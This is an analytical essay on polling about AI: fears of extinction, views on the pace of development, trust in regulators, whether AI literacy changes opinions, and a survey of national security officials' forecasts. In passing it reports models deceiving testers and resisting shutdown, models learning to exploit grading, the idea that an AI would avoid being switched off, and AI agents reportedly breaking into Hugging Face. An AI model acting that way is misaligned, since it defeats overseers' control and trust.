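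Misinformation and privacy worry even more people, although the best figures cover technology in general rather than AI specifically. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy. Some of them were presumably thinking of social media. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that a majority expected AI to put people's personal information at risk.

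Loss of control is harder to measure because pollsters ask about it in different ways. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 33% leaves out people who worry about both dangers but more about human misuse. When people could express both worries, in a poll reported that month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

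### How many people fear extinction?

In September, Quinnipiac asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The most widely quoted figure, 73%, combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. About two weeks later, 33% of adults in the Ipsos survey saw a high risk of extinction from AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that summer, reported in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

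These figures are compatible because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent can be very concerned about meningitis without expecting their child to catch it. The word "potentially" in Quinnipiac's question also makes it easy to agree. The 73% is good evidence that most Americans don't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. The 27% is a better guide to that.

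A comparison with YouGov's survey on technology is more puzzling. In that survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 32 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure for AI. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will, so the broader question should get the higher figure. Differences in wording and interview method probably explain part of the gap, since Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone and YouGov uses a volunteer web panel. But the simplest explanation is that many people think of AI as an extinction risk only when the question names it.

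Answers in people's own words show a similar pattern. In November 2021, Pew Research Center asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI to explain why. *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that job losses were the most common reason, and that fewer than one in ten mentioned AI becoming too powerful. The concerned group made up 37% of adults, so less than 4% of all adults mentioned this worry. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the share may well be higher now, although few people volunteered a negative view of AI in Pew's 2026 survey either.

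Fear of extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. One likely reason is that President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and many people take their cue on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already support or oppose.

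### Concern and priority

People can say they are concerned about AI without ranking it above any other issue, so their priorities are clearer when they have to choose which issues matter most. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two.

Oddly, believing that AI will probably cause human extinction seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter treats it as a leading issue. If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI in their top two issues, then about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other 73% of voters, the share was between 5% and 6%, or about 4% of all voters. Allowing for rounding, there is no clear difference between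 the two groups.

The poll's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Most issues get low figures in questions about top issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, voters picked a biggest and a second-biggest issue from 16 options, so the average option could get no more than 12.5%. A voter struggling with rent may put the cost of living first and still want the government to do something about AI. Some of the 27% may also have answered without having a real opinion, which would explain why their answer had so little connection with the rest.

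Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, compared the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022. Polls showed that the change would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% of voters did expect AI to become a more important political issue.

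### How fast AI should develop

Answers about the pace of AI are unusually stable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it too slow. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026), from February, reports shares of 63%, 19% and 2%, with another 16% choosing "not sure".

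In Pew's survey, an explicit "not sure" option seems to have drawn people from the other two answers rather than from "too quickly". If many people who say "too quickly" had no real view, some of them should have chosen "not sure". The surveys were seven months apart, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is some evidence that the majority holds the view it reports. Estimates still vary with the wording. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in early May. Three weeks later, with a similar question, the figure was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the overall share must have been below 71%.

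Support for slowing or stopping AI development depends much more on which options a survey offers. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people apparently support a pause because it is the only strong measure in the question.

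The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, has shown the same effect within a single poll of 1,007 likely voters. When the choice was between banning more powerful AI and not regulating it, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% preferred the ban and 66% preferred the standards. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore each cite an accurate figure from this poll that favours their side.

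### Differences between countries

Americans are more negative about AI than most of the world. In September 2026, Gallup reported results from 37 countries, with more worry in Western countries than elsewhere (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

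Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across its 25 countries, more people were concerned than excited, and in no country were more than three in ten mainly excited. But Pew again let people say they were equally excited and concerned, and in many countries this was the most common answer. Someone who feels both can still report positive feelings overall to Gallup.

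Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that almost equal numbers of people were excited and nervous about AI, and often the same people were both. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an international average of 50%, and only 29% were excited. The international average calls for some caution because Ipsos interviews people online, and in several poorer countries its respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

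People in richer countries are also more likely to have heard about AI. Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the US had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. These countries differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether hearing about AI makes people worry.

### Trust in governments and companies

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of people in the US trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. These figures partly reflect how much people trust their government in general, so it is more useful to compare trust on AI with trust on other issues.

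ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party Americans trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 49% trusted neither. The next highest figure was 41%, for reducing corruption in government, and the figures for healthcare and the economy were about 30%. Distrust of politicians on AI therefore goes beyond their general unpopularity. Some of it may arise because people don't know what the parties propose, since neither has a long record on AI. AP-NORC found a lower figure for neither party, 39%, but in both polls it was well above the share who trusted either party.

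Public trust in companies is no higher. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. The Bentley-Gallup survey found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but many doubt its ability to do so. Two-thirds said in an Ipsos poll that it was doing too little, according to ABC News, and a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in its ability to regulate AI properly. People could hold both views if they think a weak regulator is better than none, or if they distrust the government because it has done so little. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey most often wanted scientific organisations and national regulators to decide how advanced AI develops, with AI companies in fourth place. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies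 meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

### How specialists' views compare

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts working in the US the same questions in 2024. It found the experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 39% of the experts. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes wide gaps between experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare.

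The gap between the experts' answers and the public's is a poor measure of how wrong the public is. People who present papers at AI conferences specialise in building AI, and a labour economist would be a better judge of its effect on jobs. They have also chosen careers in AI, which few people do if they expect it to be harmful. And since nobody has a complete list of AI experts, Pew could not draw a random sample, so its figures describe only the experts who answered.

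The comparison is also limited because experts and the public must be asked identical questions. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that her team asks the public only about high-level attitudes and avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even then, around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions. A survey that puts the same questions to both groups can therefore compare their general optimism, but not the detailed judgements on which experts might be expected to do best.

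The experts and the public had similar views on regulation. More than half of each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far, so an expert can be optimistic about AI and still want stricter rules for it.

Forecasting panels make it easier to compare experts' views with the public's because participants give numbers and dates that can be checked later. In LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts expected 10% of US adults to use an AI companion every day by 2027 and 30% by 2040. The public's forecasts were lower.

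### Disagreements about facts and about values

How many jobs AI will eliminate by 2044 is a factual question, though nobody knows the answer yet. Whether AI is developing "too quickly" is partly a question of values, because it depends on which risks a person will accept for which benefits. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about the pace if one has a sick child who needs a new drug and the other has a secure life that AI might disrupt.

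Questions about extinction mix factual beliefs with judgments about how much risk is acceptable. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the median answer to most versions was 5%. A voter who says extinction is likely disagrees with most of these researchers about the facts. A voter who says the risk is high may not, because a 5% chance is low for rain but very high for a plane crash. Knowing how to train an AI model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much of that risk other people should bear.

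Specialists' answers, like the public's, change with the wording of the question. Taken together, the same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year difference is hard to justify. These forecasts predate much of AI's recent progress, and researchers would probably give earlier dates now, but there is no reason to think that wording no longer affects their answers.

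Specialists also disagree with each other. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported that he fears training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. The same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They expect those capabilities to keep improving fast and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence.

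A leading specialist agrees with members of the public who expect an AI catastrophe by 2029, and another agrees with those who expect AI to change society gradually. At least one of these views is mistaken, but a pollster can't tell which by comparing people's answers with expert opinion. The disagreement is mostly factual, so events may eventually settle it, although three years without a takeover wouldn't prove that the risk had been low.

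## Does learning more about AI change people's views?

Specialists who disagree with the public about a technology often conclude that the public lacks knowledge and that more information would resolve the disagreement. Critics call this view the deficit model. They usually trace it to *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), a report by a committee of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The report argued that a better public understanding of science would improve people's decisions and make the country more prosperous.

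If the model is right, people who know more about science should approve of it noticeably more. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Nick Allum and colleagues tested this by pooling 193 national surveys from 40 countries. They found a correlation of about 0.08 between knowing scientific facts and approving of science, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in approval that goes with variation in knowledge, about 0.6%, so someone's score on a science quiz is almost useless for guessing whether they approve of science.

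People's views also depend on their values and whom they trust. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,540 US adults. The people who did best on science and arithmetic questions were the most divided about climate change, because higher scores went with more concern among people with egalitarian values and less among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Government scientists said that limits on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years, because the scientists had misjudged how upland soil holds radioactive caesium. The farmers distrusted official advice because they had seen it fail, so teaching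 them radiation physics would not have restored their trust.

Defenders of the model reply that knowledge still has a measurable effect. In *Science in Society* (2004), Patrick Sturgis and Nick Allum found that scientific knowledge was an important predictor of British attitudes to science, though its effect depended on what else people knew. A small average correlation can also hide larger effects in opposite directions. In 1995 Geoffrey Evans and John Durant reported that better-informed Britons were more supportive of science in general but less supportive of morally contentious research.

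People on opposite sides of the argument about AI each hold a version of the deficit model, expecting that people who learn more will come to agree with them. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all of them chose customers who knew more about AI. Campaigners for regulation expect people who learn what AI can do to want limits on it. Values and trust complicate both predictions. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, found in a 2023 national German survey that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they thought current policy was adequate. Seeking out information mainly affected whether they had heard of the rules.

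### Opinion by knowledge score

The campaigners' best evidence is the survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute, which compared people's opinions with their scores on a quiz about AI's abilities. High scorers were both more worried about advanced AI and more impressed by some of its benefits.

| Opinion | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
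| Loss of control is a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Nobody should develop Superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Nobody should develop Expert-level AI, at least until it is proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop Superhuman AI | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop Expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

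The 31-point difference on extinction is too large to be due to chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, its margin of error is roughly ±7 points.

Averaged over the six risks of Superhuman AI in the survey, high scorers were 25 points more likely than low scorers to call a risk a good reason not to develop it. Some of this gap may exist because high scorers are readier to call any reason "good". Averaged over the six benefits, they were also 8 points more likely to call a benefit a good reason to develop it. If this readiness raised both figures equally, it would account for about a third of the gap on risks. High scorers were also older and better educated, and the comparison doesn't adjust for either.

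The bigger problem is that two of the 16 items in the score are the disputed ones on deception and resisting shutdown. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to have heard of the tests in which models did both, so they are more likely to earn those two points. The points would move someone who gets ten of the other 14 items right from the moderate group to the high group. The scoring may therefore create part of the link between "knowledge" and concern.

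A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Across the whole sample, 66% called extinction a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI. Suppose these worried people got each of the two items right 60% of the time, everyone else got them right 30% of the time, and both did equally well on the other 14. Worried people would then score 0.6 points higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve that puts 24% of people in the high group and 15% in the low group, as in the survey, worried people would make up about 73% of the high group and 56% of the low group. This 17-point gap would appear even if worry had no link to the rest of what people know. With milder assumptions (55% and 40%), the gap would be about 8 points. Bryson Gillette could settle the matter by recalculating the scores from its existing data without the two items.

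The sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, mentions none of this in its summary. It wrote that people who know more about AI "demand tighter safeguards", which the institute itself campaigns for. The figures are still useful as evidence that well-informed people are not the only ones who object to Superhuman AI. Among low scorers, 49% opposed developing it under current conditions and 23% were in favour.

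### Why self-rated knowledge points the other way

Among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. So did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning, and 39% of tech workers, daily users of AI and low scorers. Depending on which measure of understanding it chose, a newspaper could use this survey to report that people who understand AI want it restricted, or that they are unusually willing to leave it unrestricted.

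Self-rated knowledge partly measures confidence and involvement in the industry. Among supporters of developing Expert-level AI under current conditions, 64% were male, 20% worked in tech, and 40% used AI tools every day. They were also younger than average. Tech workers, like the AI experts in Pew's survey, chose their field, and they also have something to lose if a government slows it down.

Some of them may also know a great deal that the quiz didn't test. A programmer can be good at training models without having read about shutdown tests. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. If experts haven't heard this argument, their lack of worry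 doesn't mean they have rejected it, though they might after hearing it.

Another possible explanation is that some of the self-described experts were not really experts. Slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among AI and machine-learning workers, so at least 52% must have supported that too. This means at least 4% supported both heavy regulation and no restrictions, and the true overlap is probably larger. Respondents who clicked "support" for every policy, claimed to be experts and did badly on the quiz would help produce this pattern.

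### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

The evidence also counts against the executives' version of the deficit model. In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In one, they gave 234 American undergraduates a 25-question test on AI, showed them an essay by ChatGPT and asked how they would use such a tool for four written assignments. Students answered on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (hand in its work unchanged). Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a 0.05-point drop in willingness, so a student who got ten more right would be half a point less willing. Although 42% of the students failed an attention check, the result held without them.

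The researchers explain this by comparing AI to a magic trick, which loses its charm for people who know how it works. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem may feel awe and want to use it. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the relationship reversed, and people who knew more about AI preferred it more. Knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in willingness to use AI in a study of 1,006 people, and 0.5% in another of 1,000.

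That last study seems to contradict the Future of Life Institute's survey, because it found that people who knew more about AI were less afraid of its effect on humanity. The most likely reason is that the tests covered different things. Tully and colleagues used 17 questions, which chatbots drafted from a published list of AI skills, while Bryson Gillette asked about current abilities, including two alarming ones. Fearing AI in general is also different from thinking that possible extinction is a good reason not to build a particular kind of AI.

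Even the link between AI knowledge and willingness to use AI is not settled. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with higher AI literacy were more likely to side with a chatbot against human experts. A review, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), suggests that the relationship may be nonlinear. Novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge trust it about as much as it deserves, and some heavy users rely on it too much. Studies that sample different groups could therefore report opposite results.

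### Experiments with information and arguments

None of these surveys can show that learning about AI changes people's views, because people who are already worried about AI may read more about it. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the information.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and a control group read nothing. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

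The balanced statement, the closest of the three to neutral teaching, raised it by 4.0 points. All three statements, even the optimistic one, also slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, so some of the effect may come just from making people think about the subject. But the statements didn't make people more willing to act. The optimistic and balanced ones lowered willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points, and only around 3% of all participants signed one.

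Warnings about AI catastrophe have small and specific effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Their belief that AI could cause a catastrophe rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The experiments found no consistent evidence for critics' argument that such warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about those harms than about catastrophe.

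Telling people that powerful AI is close has even less effect on what they want governments to do. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some of their 2,440 US participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Support for retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it easier to believe. The earlier dates might be more persuasive today because AI has improved so much since the experiment.

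Demonstrations may change people's views more than forecasts do. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others, who showed workers a video of an LLM doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly argues that campaigners should talk less about extinction, because there is little evidence that prominent warnings have increased public interest in regulation. It is plausible that demonstrations work better, but a proper test would randomly assign people in the same study to a forecast or a demonstration.

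The content of an article about AI probably affects readers' views more than its wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people articles that described AI either in human terms, such as saying it "thinks", or in mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. Another 97 people read articles about severe dangers from AI, and afterwards they were more pessimistic about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Surprisingly, the evidence on whether they became more worried about loss of control was inconclusive. This part of the study had no control group, and the questions about loss of control and safety testing differed before and after reading.

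The most dramatic result comes from the study with the weakest design. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long event about a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and gave the talk. The 89 people who answered both times estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad bands and 61% stayed in the same one. The average rose by only 6 points.

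Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The deficit model predicts this, but it could also happen if newcomers are easier to persuade. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker.

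Favourable information also changes people's views. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that messages about agreement among scientists increased support for AI. People's views mostly shift in the direction of whatever they have just read, so whether an informed public will agree with a campaigner depends partly on who informs it.

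It isn't clear how long these effects last. The experiments by Battiston, Hoes, Menon and Hou and their co-authors, like the Harvard poll, measured opinions in the same session in which people received the information, but longer follow-ups are possible. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues went back to people two months after a chatbot had argued with them about a conspiracy theory and found that their belief in it was still lower. The effect of reading a few headlines may fade faster than that of a conversation, and days of study and discussion with other people may do more than either.

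### Laws and programmes to raise AI literacy

Governments have begun to write AI literacy into law without waiting for this evidence. Article 4 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Its 2024 wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this direct duty, according to *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

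The duty survived in a weaker form, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the company blog 9am, organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, and even a freelancer who drafts a proposal with a chatbot counts as a deployer. Organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic. But the change makes the law's effect harder to judge, since an employer can comply fully while its staff learn nothing. One of the Act's stated reasons for AI literacy is to enable democratic control of the technology, yet Article 4 does nothing for voters who don't use AI at work.

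The Consumers LEARN AI Act, a US bill, would have the Secretary of Commerce write a national strategy and run a multilingual campaign to teach the public what AI can and can't do, where they encounter it and how to avoid deception. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) recounts that Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat whom she advised, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2024, and that it returned in May 2025, combined with another bill on AI education. Her February 2026 list of AI measures from the current Congress does not include it. To support her case, Wagstaff cites 891 legal decisions that mention problems with generative AI, such as lawyers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. These decisions show that ignorance about AI does harm, but they don't show that a public campaign would reduce it.

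Some evidence suggests that short lessons improve AI literacy, though most of it rests on self-ratings. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of an LLM in training. The 141 people who took it rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a control group, a moderate difference. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the whole fall to the tutorial. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), people rated their own AI literacy at 3.56 before an interactive lesson on LLMs and 3.77 after it. A course that raises only self-rated knowledge may make people more confident without improving their understanding, and self-rated and tested knowledge can be associated with opposite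 opinions.

The best evidence that learning about AI has a practical benefit comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some of them first read a warning of fewer than 60 words, which said that chatbots can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%, without significantly reducing their trust in generative AI.

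The warning's effect was small in absolute terms. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that by 2.1 points. This is a quarter rather than a half, presumably because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Orchinik and Rand measured the effect immediately, and they didn't test whether the warning makes people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth. Still, this is a randomised test of what people do with a piece of knowledge, which is a better guide for a literacy campaign than asking them how much they have learned.

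Some people want to apply the same remedy to lawmakers. Laura Davis, co-founder of the AI start-up USLege, argues in *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn’t America fluent?* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that a legislator who isn't fluent in AI can't tell when a lobbyist misrepresents what a system does. Davis teaches legislators about AI, so she has an interest in people accepting this argument. But the deficit model is most plausible here, because knowledge matters much more for spotting a false claim about a product than for deciding how much risk to accept.

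## What do legislators and officials know and expect?

Pollsters almost never test what legislators and officials know about AI. They ask for opinions, forecasts and ratings of the person's own understanding, and the main surveys include no factual quiz. Politicians do sometimes agree to be tested. In 2012 pollsters working for the Royal Statistical Society asked 97 British MPs for the probability of tossing two heads in a row, and 40% got it right. A quiz on AI could also be short. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the public, scored knowledge with three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes.

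MPs' ratings of their own understanding of AI may not match what they know. In May 2023 YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reported that 23% "understand the full implications of the technology", although the MPs had only rated their own understanding. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (2026) compared teachers' self-ratings with their answers to 25 multiple-choice questions and found that the two did not match. The 23% may therefore include overconfident MPs and leave out some who didn't claim to understand AI's implications because they knew that specialists disagree about them.

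Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* reports that 69% of the MPs also lacked confidence in existing regulators, which the government then planned to rely on to govern AI. Among Conservative MPs 7% were confident, and among Labour MPs 6%, or about four Conservatives and two Labour MPs in this sample. The survey covers the previous parliament, and more than half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to the Commons. Savanta's *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026) covers 100 current MPs, but not their views on AI.

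American politicians have been similarly modest about their knowledge of AI. When Raasch interviewed members of Congress for Fox News, Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who had read a couple of books on the subject, rated himself five out of ten. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, doubted that anyone in Congress was an expert, although Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, in which 52% felt inadequately informed about AI and 30% adequately informed. Many also answered "I don't know" to other questions, which suggests that the low self-ratings were sincere.

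### What national security practitioners expect

The most detailed recent survey of officials' expectations comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) put more than 70 questions to 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence officials.

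Most respondents expected very capable AI soon. The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. 63% of respondents expected such systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035. The survey defined "ASI-like" systems (short for artificial superintelligence) as significantly surpassing humans in all domains. The median forecast for these systems was 2038, though 20 respondents said AI would never reach that level.

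The public seems to expect superintelligence sooner than these practitioners do. In autumn 2025, about half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected Superhuman AI within five years, by late 2030. The survey defined Superhuman AI much as IST defined ASI-like systems, but its wording may account for some of the difference. The two surveys' AGI forecasts are not comparable, because Bryson Gillette's Expert-level AI has to match specialists only at many kinds of task, while IST's AGI-like system has to match people at everything.

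Some of the practitioners had trouble with the forecasting questions. IST asked each of them to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the system arriving. A higher probability can't have an earlier year, but 17 of the 111 gave the years in a jumbled order, and another two had them exactly backwards. IST kept the middle forecast of those 17 and discarded the other two. This was the closest the survey came to testing respondents, and the mistakes may be due as much to the question's wording as to respondents' own confusion.

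### Losing control of AI

The median respondent estimated a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered at both ends of the scale.

One likely reason for the spread is that people understood the question differently. "Outside human control" covers both an AI agent that breaks into a computer it should have left alone and an AI system that nobody can ever switch off. Someone thinking of the first might say 75% and someone thinking of the second might say 5%, even if they agree on how likely each is. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anyone who counts that as operating outside human control would now have to answer 100%.

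Judging by their answers about catastrophe, many respondents seem to have had a recoverable loss of control in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. If 87% saw at least a 10% chance of loss of control, then at least six in ten thought loss of control was that likely but such a catastrophe was not. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

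IST's spokespeople have overstated these results. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so the typical respondent thought this probably wouldn't happen.

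### How much risk they would accept

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a figure.

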